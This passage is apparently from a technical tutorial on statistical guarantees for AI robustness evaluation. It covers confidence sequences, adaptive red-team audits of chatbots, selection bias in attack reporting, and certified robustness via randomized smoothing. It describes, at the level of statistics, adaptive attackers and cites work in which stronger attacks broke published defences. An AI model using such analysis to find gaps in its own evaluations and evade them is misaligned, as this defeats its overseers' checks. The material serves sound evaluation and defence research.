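Choosing $\lambda$ after seeing the count isn't allowed. An evaluator who did so would publish a limit of 0.30% with no failures and 0.57% with one. The stopping attacker could make one of these limits false 6.0% of the time, even without counting any opportunities after a second failure. Changing $\lambda$ partway through based on earlier results doesn't invalidate the supermartingale, but the resulting bound applies to a weighted average in which some trials count more than others.

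An evaluator who can't guess the number of failures can use several values of $\lambda$ at once. It divides the starting dollar among several gamblers, one for each value, and adds up their wealth. The total is

$$M_t^{\text{mix}} = \sum_k w_k \exp\left(-\lambda_k F_t + (1-e^{-\lambda_k})R_t\right),$$

where the weights $w_k$ sum to 1. A weighted average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies to the total, and the limit is the value of $R_t$ at which the total reaches $1/\alpha$. This is called a *mixture*. With $m$ equal weights, one successful gambler needs $m/\alpha$ dollars' worth of growth, so the mixture adds at most $\ln m$ to the term $\ln(1/\alpha)$ in that gambler's limit. Khosravi and Huo run 14 bet sizes in parallel with equal weights, which adds at most 2.6 to the 3.0 needed at the 5% level.

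The mixture can also be continuous. Spreading the weight evenly over all values of $e^{-\lambda}$ between 0 and 1 gives

$$M_t^{\text{mix}} = \int_0^1 u^{F_t}\, e^{(1-u)R_t}\,du .$$

With no failures, this equals $(e^{R_t}-1)/R_t$, which reaches 20 when $R_t$ is 4.51. For other failure counts, a computer can find the limit by numerical search. The table compares the 95% upper limits after 1,000 trials.

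| Failures | Exact binomial (i.i.d. only) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | Even mixture | Azuma–Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 1.16% | 0.47% | 0.32% | 0.45% | 3.87% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 1.27% | 0.63% | 0.63% | 0.69% | 3.97% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 1.50% | 0.95% | 1.26% | 1.07% | 4.17% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 2.31% | 2.06% | 3.47% | 2.18% | 4.87% |
| 30 | 4.05% | 4.63% | 5.22% | 9.79% | 4.90% | 6.87% |

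The mixture never gives the best of the adaptive limits when there is at least 1 failure, but it is always close to the best. Unlike a limit with a single $\lambda$, it also keeps improving as the test gets longer. With $\lambda = 1$, every failure adds 1.58 to the limit on $R_t$, so the limit on the average stays at least 58% above the observed failure rate however many trials there are. After a million trials with 10,000 failures, the $\lambda = 1$ limit is 1.58%, the mixture limit is 1.04%, and the exact binomial limit is 1.02%.

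No choice of weights is best at every sample size. Howard and colleagues explain in their paper on confidence sequences that tightening a bound over one range of times loosens it over another. For Poisson-like processes, they use a mixture based on the gamma distribution, with a setting that controls which sample size the bound is optimised for. An evaluator who plans 1,000 trials and expects a handful of failures loses little by using $\lambda = 1$, but one who may continue to 100,000 trials should use a mixture.

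### The cost of adaptation, and its limits

For a robust system, allowing the attacker to adapt raises the limit on the average by at most a few tenths of a percentage point. In the table, the limit with $\lambda = 1$ is higher than the exact binomial limit by 0.17 points with no failures, 0.18 points with 3 and 0.37 points with 10. When there are no failures, an evaluator can make up the difference by running about 58% more trials.

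Part of the difference is unrelated to adaptation. If the trials were i.i.d. and the evaluator looked only once, the standard exponential bound with $\lambda = 1$ would give practically the same limit of 0.47%, because it too replaces exact binomial probabilities with a simpler expression. Making that bound valid at all times and against a learning attacker does not loosen it further. For confidence sequences that narrow towards zero width, Howard and colleagues put the width at less than double that of the usual large-sample interval, and one of their mixtures stays within that factor while the sample size grows 100,000-fold.

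Stopping early can save more samples than the extra width adds. Voráček tested whether an image classifier's predictions withstand small changes to the image, which researchers usually check with 100,000 random samples per image. At one setting, a betting confidence sequence needed about 530 samples on average to reach a decision, compared with nearly 2,000 for an earlier method that tested in stages. Those samples were i.i.d., but an evaluator facing an adaptive attacker can also stop early when the evidence is clear.

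The adaptive limit still describes the same accuracy, however. When the attacker succeeded only in the last ten of 1,000 trials, the exact binomial limit was 1.69%. The adaptive limit is 2.06%, but the next attack is still certain to succeed.

A bound on the average does say something about the worst case in the other direction. The same derivation with the signs reversed gives a lower limit on the running total,

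$$R_t \ge \frac{\lambda F_t - \ln(1/\alpha)}{e^{\lambda}-1}.$$

With 10 failures in 1,000 trials and $\lambda = 1$, the average conditional failure rate is at least 0.41%. The resulting upper limit of 99.59% on average accuracy also applies to worst-case accuracy, as long as the attacks stayed in the class and the system didn't change.

No statistical procedure that uses only the logs of an evaluator's attacks can give a useful lower limit on worst-case accuracy. Suppose two chatbots respond identically to every attack the evaluator's attacker would ever try. The first also resists every request written as a poem, while the second complies with all of them, so its worst-case accuracy is zero. The attacker never writes a poem, so both chatbots produce the same logs with the same probabilities, and any procedure gives them the same limits equally often. A valid 95% procedure must report a lower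 limit of zero for the second chatbot at least 95% of the time. It must therefore do the same for the first, however many attacks that chatbot resists.

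## From the attacks tried to the worst attack

If an attacker never writes a poem, we can't tell from its logs whether a chatbot resists requests in verse or obeys them. A thorough attacker might write one by chance, though, so it matters how likely that is.

Suppose the attack class contains $N$ different messages, and imagine $N$ flawed chatbots. Each gives in to exactly one message, a different one for each chatbot, and resists all the others. Their worst-case accuracy is zero, so a valid 95% procedure can give each of them a lower limit above zero at most 5% of the time. Now suppose an evaluator tests a flawless chatbot with $m$ messages, choosing each in the light of earlier replies. A flawed chatbot would give the same replies until the evaluator happened to send the one message that works. Averaged over the $N$ flawed chatbots, the chance of sending it is at most $m/N$. Therefore,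 for the flawless chatbot,

$$P(\text{lower limit on worst-case accuracy} > 0) \le 0.05 + \frac{m}{N}.$$

With 1,000 messages from a class of a million, this is 5.1%. There are so many possible English messages of up to 2,000 characters that the second term is practically zero. Even a perfect chatbot would therefore receive a lower limit of zero in about 19 evaluations out of 20. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a related result about estimating a system's risk in use. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't remove the worst-case error when the queries are few and the inputs that trigger the failure are rare.

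To get a useful lower limit, an evaluator has to assume something about the system, the attack class or the attacker's skill.

### Assumptions about the system

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, asked when someone who can only query a classifier can measure its accuracy under the worst permitted change to each input. In their simplest example, the classifier labels points on a plane according to which side of a straight line they fall on. The attacker may move a point anywhere within a diamond centred on it. Querying the point and the diamond's four corners shows whether the attacker can change the label, because a line that separates the point from any part of the diamond also separates the point from at least one corner. The evaluator can then draw inputs at random, make these five queries for each, and treat the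 worst case for each input as one ordinary trial.

If the attacker can instead move the point up to a fixed distance in any direction, the permitted region is a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough, because the line can always cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of the queried points. A finite number is enough if the evaluator accepts an approximate answer, which may count a point as vulnerable if the attacker could change its label by moving it 1% further than the rules allow. A polygon with 23 corners fits between the disc and one with a 1% larger radius, so 23 queries around each point are enough.

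Ashtiani and colleagues use the term *witness set* for a set of points whose labels settle the question, and they describe classifiers that have none. If a classifier may mislabel a single isolated point anywhere, blurring the boundary doesn't help, because that point can always be one the evaluator didn't query.

A chatbot seems closer to this last case. Nobody has found a short list of messages such that a chatbot that resists all of them also resists every other message. Proofs that cover all permitted changes to an input need a substitute for such a list.

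### A list of attacks fixed in advance

The evaluator can also make the attack class finite. Say it writes 100 exact messages before the test and sends each one 1,000 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The chatbot's replies vary at random, so each message has its own failure rate. Suppose none of the 100,000 trials ends in failure.

For a single message, the exact 95% upper limit would be 0.30%. But each of the 100 limits has its own chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false may be far above 5%. The *union bound* deals with this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events depend on one another. If the evaluator allows each limit an error probability of 0.05/100, all 100 are correct together with at least 95% confidence. With $K$ messages, $n$ trials of each and no failures, the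 limit is

$$U = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{K}\right)^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20 + \ln K}{n}.$$

For 100 messages, this gives a limit of 0.76%. The limit rises slowly as the list grows, to 1.21% for 10,000 messages and 1.67% for a million, but testing a million messages would take a billion trials.

An evaluator who only wants the worst-case accuracy over the list can skip the correction and take the highest of the 100 ordinary 95% limits. Nobody knows which message is the most dangerous, but the answer doesn't depend on the test results. The highest limit can be too low only if the limit for that particular message is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. With no failures, the worst-case failure rate over the list is therefore at most 0.30% at 95% confidence, and worst-case accuracy is at least 99.70%.

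The correction matters when the evaluator makes a separate claim about each message. If one message succeeds ten times and the other 99 never do, the worst-case limit is 1.69% without the correction and about 2.5% with it. But the evaluator needs the corrected limits to also claim that each of the other 99 messages succeeds at most 0.76% of the time.

The limit of 0.30% also covers adaptive attackers, provided they choose from the list and start a new conversation for every attempt. Whatever such an attacker has learned, its next attempt is no more likely to succeed than the most dangerous message on the list. Within ten attempts it succeeds with probability at most $1-(1-0.0030)^{10}$, or about 3%. This gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy against attackers who learn, but it does not cover an attacker who changes even one word of a message.

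### Measuring the strongest attack found

An evaluator who wants to show that a system is weak instead needs a lower bound on the failure rate, which gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The natural approach of trying many attacks and reporting the results of the most successful one is biased.

Suppose all 100 messages have a true failure rate of 1%. The counts will vary by chance, and about half the time the highest will be 19 or more out of 1,000. For 19 failures, the ordinary 95% lower limit on the failure rate is 1.2%, which is above the true rate. Any count of 16 or more gives a lower limit that is too high, and at least one of the 100 messages reaches 16 in about 99% of such evaluations. This is *selection bias*. The evaluator picks the message with the most failures partly because chance raised its count, then uses that same count to estimate its failure rate.

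The union bound corrects this too. With an error probability of 0.05/100 for each message, 19 failures give a lower limit of about 0.8%. However, the evaluator has to know how many candidate attacks there were, and that number may not be defined when the attacker adapts. An attacker who writes each message after reading the last reply could have written millions of others.

Fixing the attack and then running new trials of it avoids this difficulty, as it did for the attacker who succeeded ten times in a row at the end of a test. The ordinary binomial limit then holds no matter how many attacks the attacker considered. If the chosen message has a true failure rate of 1%, 1,000 new trials will produce about 10 failures, and 10 failures give a lower limit of 0.54% on that rate.

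The same bias can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a chatbot, each with a failure rate of 1%, and releases the version with the fewest failures. A version that fails 4 or fewer times in 1,000 trials gets an upper limit below 1%. Any one version has a 2.9% chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 95%. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again before publishing a limit.

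Even with fresh trials, accuracy under the strongest attack found is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

### Ignoring small groups of inputs

The evaluator can also restrict the worst case to failures that affect a reasonable share of inputs, such as groups that make up at least 5% of a known input distribution. A limit on the overall failure rate then implies a limit for every such group. If at most 0.30% of all inputs lead to failure, then at most $0.30/5$, or 6%, of any one group can fail, even if all the failures fall in that group.

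This simple bound is useful only for very accurate systems. If a system fails on 5% of inputs overall, a single group could contain all the failures, so the bound on that group's accuracy is zero. To learn more, the evaluator has to look for the group where the system does worst.

Zhou and colleagues designed their audits for this search. The *auditor*, who may be a person or a program, repeatedly picks a subgroup of inputs, draws an input from it at random, and has someone score the system's answer. The auditor may use all earlier scores to choose the next subgroup and to decide when to stop. A subgroup counts as a *failure mode* if it makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of inputs and its average score is below a threshold $q$. The audit tests two hypotheses at once:

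- The *model's null*: every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of inputs has an average score of at least $q$.
- The *auditor's null*: from some point within the first $m$ observations onwards, every subgroup the auditor picks has an average score below $q$. The number $m$ is the auditor's budget.

Rejecting the model's null means the auditor has shown that a failure mode exists, and rejecting the auditor's null means the system passes the audit. The two nulls can't both be true, because an auditor who keeps picking failing subgroups has found a failure mode. The evaluator can therefore test each at the 5% level and still have at most a 5% chance overall of rejecting a true null.

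Both hypotheses can be false, however, when the system has a failure mode that the auditor doesn't find. The system then passes without any statistical error in the test.

### The bets behind the audit

To test the model's null, Zhou and colleagues use the likelihood-ratio bets described earlier. In the simplest version, the auditor bets that accuracy is $q-\delta$ instead of $q$. With $q = 85\%$ and $\delta = 20$ percentage points, a wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. If the auditor has found a subgroup in which accuracy really is 65%, the wealth takes about 25 observations to reach 20 dollars at its expected rate of growth, which lets the auditor reject the model's null at the 5% level. The test needs so few observations because 65% is far below 85%. Separating a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%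 took about 1,250 observations.

A second version of the test replaces the fixed value of $q-\delta$ with an estimate from earlier scores, as Voráček's bets do.

Both versions lose money while the auditor is still searching. Suppose the auditor spends its first 60 observations on subgroups with 95% accuracy, using the fixed bet. Its wealth will typically shrink to about three millionths of a dollar, and it will then need about 129 observations in the failing subgroup to reach 20 dollars. The *changepoint* versions hedge against a slow start by dividing the initial dollar among many possible starting times:

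$$E_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j\, E_{j:t}.$$

Here $E_{j:t}$ is the wealth from betting one dollar at observation $j$ and continuing until observation $t$, and the weights $w_j$, fixed in advance, sum to at most 1. With equal weights on 250 possible starting times, the share that starts betting at observation 61 has lost nothing during the search. It starts with 1/250 of a dollar but needs about 70 observations instead of 129. After a search of only 30 observations, the difference shrinks to about 70 observations instead of 77.

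### Why a system can't pass before the budget runs out

The audit can find a failure mode at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test has a useful chance of passing the system before observation $m$. The proof compares two auditors who make the same choices up to observation $m-1$. From observation $m$ onwards, one picks only failing subgroups, and the other keeps returning to healthy ones. Their data before observation $m$ have the same distribution, so a test that passed the second auditor's system early more than 5% of the time would wrongly pass the first auditor's system just as often. The argument is the same as for the two chatbots, with future choices in place of untried messages.

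To test the auditor's null, we therefore start with a fresh dollar at observation $m$ and bet that accuracy is above $q$. If $q = 85\%$ and we bet on an accuracy of 95%, 27 correct answers in a row are enough to pass.

Rejecting the auditor's null shows only that at least one subgroup picked from observation $m$ onwards met the threshold. If the system fails at chemistry and the auditor asks only biology questions after its budget runs out, the system will probably pass.

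Passing implies robustness only if the auditor is *consistent*. Zhou and colleagues call an auditor consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the average scores of the subgroups it picks converge to a value below $q$. They prove that with a consistent auditor, as the budget grows without limit, the auditor's null is false exactly when the model's null is true, so passing would be equivalent to having no failure modes.

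The theorem doesn't give a budget at which this becomes approximately true. An auditor can need 50 observations to find one failure mode and 50,000 to find another, and still be consistent. Consistency is also a demanding condition. Zhou and colleagues suggest several search methods that they expect to satisfy it, including algorithms that balance testing the worst subgroup found so far against exploring others. But an auditor who never stops exploring will keep picking some healthy subgroups, and so doesn't strictly meet the definition. The auditor in their simulations used a 5% exploration rate.

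### Two tests of the method

Zhou and colleagues first ran simulations based on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and physics. They set the simulated system's accuracy themselves, so they knew its true value. In one version the system was robust, with between 92% and 96% accuracy in chemistry. In the others its accuracy in chemistry was lower, falling to between 25% and 40% in the worst version, while its accuracy in biology and physics was at least 85%. The threshold was 85%, the minimum subgroup size 5% and the main budget 40 observations. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times, with up to 250 observations per run.

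The adaptive auditor was a program that predicted from a question's text whether the system would answer it correctly, and updated its predictions after every score. It found failure modes much more often than auditors that fixed their strategy in advance. It did best with the changepoint test that also estimated the failure rate. When the failure rate in the bet was fixed, adding the changepoint made little difference. An *oracle* auditor, who knew from the start where the system was weak, could reach a conclusion after as few as 15 to 25 observations, which gives an idea of what better searching could achieve.

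The weaker auditors often rejected the auditor's null, and so passed the system, even though it was failing at chemistry, which accounts for 42% of the questions. One of these auditors sampled uniformly across the known subgroups, and another followed a model of the system's weaknesses that it had learned before the audit and never updated. If accuracy is 77% in chemistry and 95% in the other two subjects, an auditor that divides its questions equally among the three measures an average of 89%, well above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues stress that such a result is mathematically correct, since the system did pass that audit, but that readers may mistake it for evidence of robustness.

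When the system was robust, every auditor passed it at a high rate, but the adaptive ones needed substantially more observations. A good auditor concentrates on the system's worst answers, so evidence in the system's favour builds up slowly, and a quick pass may mean that the auditor searched poorly.

The second study used a real system, a language model that reads clinical notes and extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts in 88% of them, but agreement by category ranged from 58%, for deciding whether a patient was a high priority, to 100%, for the date of last substance use. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold. Over 40 repetitions, the changepoint test with an estimated failure rate was again the most successful at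 detecting the problem, apart from a test that was given some weak categories beforehand. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the accuracy of any category, but it learned to sample the inaccurate ones more often.

This study also shows that an evaluator should state which sets of inputs count as subgroups, for example sets of whole categories. A single category contains only 3.6% of the comparisons, less than the 5% minimum, so a failure mode must draw on at least two categories. But if any set of inputs may count, the 12% of comparisons that the model got wrong form a subgroup with an accuracy of zero. Under that definition, no deterministic system that is wrong on 5% or more of inputs could be robust.

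The minimum size of 5% refers to a particular distribution of inputs, which is a further problem when the attacker writes its own messages. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the auditor generates test cases with a language model, the conclusions apply to the distribution of generated cases. A failure mode found this way is real, but may be rarer than 5% among users' actual requests.

### How far a clean result can shift belief

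A reader of an evaluation may want to know how much more confident in the system to be after the attacks fail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a test without any failures. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is $p$ and that it is some fraction $r$ of $p$, usually half. After $n$ independent trials with no failures, the reader should multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by

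$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n .$$

AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 entries. With that many trials and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 43%. The factor approaches 1 as $p$ falls, so a clean result is weaker evidence about rarer failures. For $r = 0.5$, Kaur gives the following numbers of trials without a failure.

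| Reduction in the odds of the higher rate | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The eight test sets Kaur examined have 250 to 2,100 items. Kaur concludes that such tests are informative about failures that occur about 1% of the time, but far too small for rare and catastrophic ones. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds when $p$ is below about 0.0014%.

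This conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice of $r$. Comparing $p$ with a failure rate of zero would halve the numbers in the table, and comparing it with $0.9p$ would multiply them by five. Neither change would make a set of 2,100 prompts adequate for a rate of 0.01%. The amount of evidence needed depends more on the reader. In Kaur's decision rule, the evidence must multiply the prior odds that the system is unsafe, $O_0$, by $1/(L\,O_0)$, where $L$ is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. With $L = 100$, a reader who starts with even odds needs evidence that reduces them by a factor of 100, while a reader who starts with odds of 1 to 100 needs none.

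Kaur also finds that a test result that includes a failure can support a lower failure rate. One failure in 520 trials supports rates of $p$ and $p/2$ equally when $p$ is about 0.27%. When $p$ is higher, one failure is fewer than we would expect at that rate, so it supports $p/2$. Similarly, the customer-service chatbot's 3 failures in 1,000 trials multiply the odds of 0.5% over 0.25% by 0.66, but the odds of 0.1% over 0.05% by 4.9. These comparisons concern the average failure rate under one way of choosing attacks. Worst-case accuracy is zero if even one message works whenever the attacker sends it, however rare such messages are.

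For adaptive attacks, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, it reduces the odds by a factor of 9. If both probabilities are 0.9, a failed campaign leaves the odds unchanged. A high success rate against known unsafe systems therefore doesn't ensure that a campaign is informative, so an evaluator should also report its success rate against acceptable ones.

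Kaur raises the factor to the power of $n$ for $n$ independent campaigns, and this step is doubtful when the question is whether the system has any serious flaw. Suppose a campaign finds 80% of possible flaws with probability 0.9 and has no chance of finding the other 20%, and suppose it never succeeds against a safe system. Then $q_1$ is 0.72, and five failed campaigns appear to reduce the odds of a flaw by a factor of about 580. But all five campaigns attack the same system. If its flaw is of the kind they can't find, they will all fail, so the true factor is

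$$0.8 \times 0.1^5 + 0.2 \approx 0.2 .$$

The odds of a flaw fall by a factor of 5, and a thousand more campaigns would hardly reduce them further. Using a new operator or random seed each time, as Kaur recommends, doesn't help unless it changes which flaws the campaign can find. In general, repeated failures by one kind of attacker can't reduce the odds of a flaw by more than a factor of $1/u$, where $u$ is the probability that, if there is a flaw, that kind of attacker could never find it.

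Kaur proposes estimating $q_1$ by running the campaign against a reference model with a known flaw. This measures how well the campaign finds flaws of that kind, but $u$ concerns kinds nobody has thought of, and past evaluators have badly underestimated $u$. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), stronger adaptive attacks broke 12 well-known defences, in most cases with success rates above 90%, whereas the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

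## Guarantees that cover every attack on a sampled input

No matter how many attack campaigns fail, the system may still have a flaw that such campaigns could not find. For a single input, an evaluator can sometimes rule this out by proving that no permitted change to the input causes a failure. The binomial bound then extends the result from the inputs checked to the population they came from.

### One proof per trial

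Suppose an attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most 8 parts in 255. The evaluator draws 1,000 images at random and gives each one to a *sound checker*, which reports "safe" only if it has proved that the classifier correctly labels the image and every permitted version of it. Each image is one trial, which fails if the checker doesn't report "safe".

The trials are i.i.d. because the images are. If 3 of them fail, the checker would withhold "safe" from at most 0.77% of all images, with 95% confidence. Every image that an attacker could exploit is among these, so worst-case accuracy is at least 99.23%. In symbols, let $v$ be the share of images for which some permitted version causes an error, and $c$ the share that the checker doesn't pass. Soundness means that $v \le c$, and therefore

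$$a_{\min} = 1 - v \ge 1 - c \ge 1 - U(k),$$

where the last step holds with 95% confidence. Three successful attacks in 1,000 trials gave the same figure of 99.23% for the chatbot, but there it applied only to the attacks made. Here it applies to every attacker who keeps to the pixel limit, including one who has studied the classifier for years.

The attacker can't choose the image, however. One who can pick any image from the population could use a vulnerable one every time.

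*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact checkers, which always determine whether a harmful change exists, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or give no answer. Exact checking is NP-complete (*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, 2021), so its running time can grow very quickly with network size. As of 2019, no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. A conservative checker is faster and keeps the bound valid, but may make it much too low. If a classifier is robust on 95% of images but the checker can prove this for only 600 of 1,000 sampled images, the lower bound on worst-case accuracy is about 57%.

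If the evaluator uses an attack search instead of a sound checker, the data give only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, as in the earlier attack tests. An evaluator can get both limits by running both programs on the same images. If the checker proves 700 of 1,000 images safe, the attack breaks 200, and neither settles the other 100, then worst-case accuracy is between 67% and 82% with 95% confidence. More images would bring these limits closer to 70% and 80%, but only a better checker or a better attack could narrow that remaining gap.

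Some methods with "certification" in their name use neither program. The algorithm in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws i.i.d. inputs and estimates how often random perturbations of each one cause an error. Its result therefore describes accuracy under random perturbations, not worst-case accuracy.

### Robustness wherever the classifier is confident

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that only a degenerate classifier could give every input a label that no small change alters, because there are always inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between two labels. The paper therefore adds an extra label for inputs that the classifier can't certify.

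*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, ICML 2025) requires robustness only where the classifier is confident. It assumes a *robustness oracle*, a procedure that returns the distance from an input to the nearest version with a different label. For a distance $\rho$ and a confidence threshold $\kappa$, a counterexample is an input that the classifier labels with confidence of at least $\kappa$ and whose distance is below $\rho$. The aim is to show that counterexamples are rare for every choice of $\rho$ and $\kappa$ at once.

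If we plot the inputs as points on a plane, each pair $(\rho, \kappa)$ marks out a corner-shaped region of counterexamples. A sample is an *$\epsilon$-net* if it contains at least one point from every such region that has probability $\epsilon$ or more. Any region without a sampled point must then have a probability below $\epsilon$. A random sample of $s$ inputs is an $\epsilon$-net with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

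$$s \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon \ln 2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 2\ln(2s) - \ln\left(1-e^{-s\epsilon/8}\right)\right).$$

The 2 in front of $\ln(2s)$ is the *VC dimension* of the regions, a measure of how many different patterns they can pick out from a set of points. The number of pixels and the size of the network don't appear, because the argument uses only the two numbers for each input.

With $\epsilon = 0.01\%$ and $\delta = 0.5\%$, the formula requires 989,534 inputs. If the evaluator fixed one confidence threshold beforehand, the simpler calculation for trials without a failure would require about 53,000. This formula needs the additional inputs to cover all thresholds at once.

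Counterexamples that make up 0.01% of all inputs may still be a large share of the confident inputs if there are few of those. Blohm and colleagues therefore consider only thresholds that at least a share $p_{\min}$ of inputs reach, and allow another 0.5% error probability for finding these thresholds from the same sample. With $p_{\min} = 1\%$, they guarantee with 99% confidence that fewer than $0.01\%/1\% = 1\%$ of the inputs above the threshold are counterexamples.

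The guarantee depends on the oracle. Blohm and colleagues used two kinds in most of their experiments. One was auto_LiRPA, a conservative checker that gives a distance within which no change can alter the label. The other was projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps towards a different label. They acknowledge that an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest harmful version. The theorem still holds with this oracle, but it then predicts how often the same attack would succeed on new inputs, and a stronger attack could succeed more often.

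The researchers tested 40 networks on handwritten digits and small photographs in 230 runs, each time deriving a guarantee from one set of images and checking it against another. The new images were consistent with the guarantee in 78 of the 80 runs with the checker and 133 of the 150 with the attack, or 211 runs in total. Excluding two groups of violations that they thought the choice of images might explain, the researchers counted 5 violations in 180 runs, or 2.8%, compared with the permitted 1%. The largest network tested with the attack had about 9.5 million parameters and took about five hours per run when the researchers had trained it to resist attacks. The largest tested with the checker had about 1.7 million.

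These runs didn't strictly test the theorem, because the inputs weren't i.i.d. draws from the population. Neither dataset contains a million images, so the researchers made more by adding random noise to the images they had. Like the paraphrased prompts discussed earlier, noisy copies of one image are not independent trials.

Blohm and colleagues also prove a version for samples from the wrong distribution. If $\Lambda$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, the limit rises from $\epsilon/p_{\min}$ to

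$$\frac{\epsilon + \Lambda}{p_{\min} - \Lambda}.$$

With the settings above, a difference of 0.1 percentage points raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a difference of 0.5 points raises it above 100%. The good agreement with new images is encouraging evidence about these networks, but the theorem guarantees such agreement only if the noisy copies are extremely close to the real distribution.

### Randomized smoothing

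Checkers work poorly on large networks because they have to analyze the network's internal calculations. *Randomized smoothing* avoids this by changing the classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, labels each copy with the original network, and returns the label with the most votes. A small change to the image hardly affects the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much.

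According to Cohen and colleagues, two earlier groups had already proved guarantees for this technique, but with smaller radii than necessary. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the vote can justify. Their procedure for one image has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel, make 100 noisy copies in this way, and note which label gets the most votes.
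2. Make 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Calculate the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit $\underline{p_A}$ on the probability of that label, usually with an error probability of $\alpha = 0.001$.
4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, certify the label within the radius
$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}),$$
and otherwise decline to certify.

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The second batch of copies avoids selection bias, because the evaluator chose the label using the first. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

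To see where the formula comes from, suppose the attacker shifts the image by a distance $d$. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The evaluator knows only that the original cloud produces the label with probability at least $\underline{p_A}$, so the proof looks for the network that satisfies this condition and loses the most votes after the shift. That network divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability of giving the label falls to

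$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Every other network does at least as well. Beyond this distance, some network with the same vote would change its label, so no larger radius is possible without further assumptions about the network.

If all 100,000 votes agree and $\alpha = 0.001$, the lower limit is

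$$\underline{p_A} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} = 0.999931.$$

The normal quantile of this lower bound is 3.81, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is about 1.9. An attacker could change 1,000 pixel values by 15/255 each and stay within that radius. Cohen and colleagues give the quantile as roughly 4, but a quantile of 4 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes.

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit on the label's probability | Certified radius, σ = 0.5 |
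|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of votes adds less to the radius than the one before. A small share of votes for other labels reduces the radius by far more than such an increase adds. If 1% of the 100,000 votes go to other labels, the radius falls from 1.9 to about 1.1.

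More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported the following results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

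The certificate applies to the voting classifier, so the company has to use the vote in its product too. Certifying an ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. In use, the classifier can take just 100 votes, which took 0.15 seconds, but it must then abstain when the vote is close. It abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force abstentions by making a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The certificate guarantees that no change within the radius alters the winner of the ideal vote, but not that a small sample of votes will identify that winner.

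Later research has extended smoothing to other kinds of attack. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the guarantee so that it doesn't need Gaussian noise or continuous data, and applies it to attackers who corrupt training labels. Voráček notes that researchers choose the noise to suit the attack, for example uniform noise when the sum of the absolute pixel changes is limited. If the noise has only a few possible values, the evaluator can try them all and needs no confidence bound. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (ICML 2026) takes a related approach to attackers who alter the training data within a limited distance. It treats training as a random process and aims to certify that the trained model's parameters stay within a safe set.

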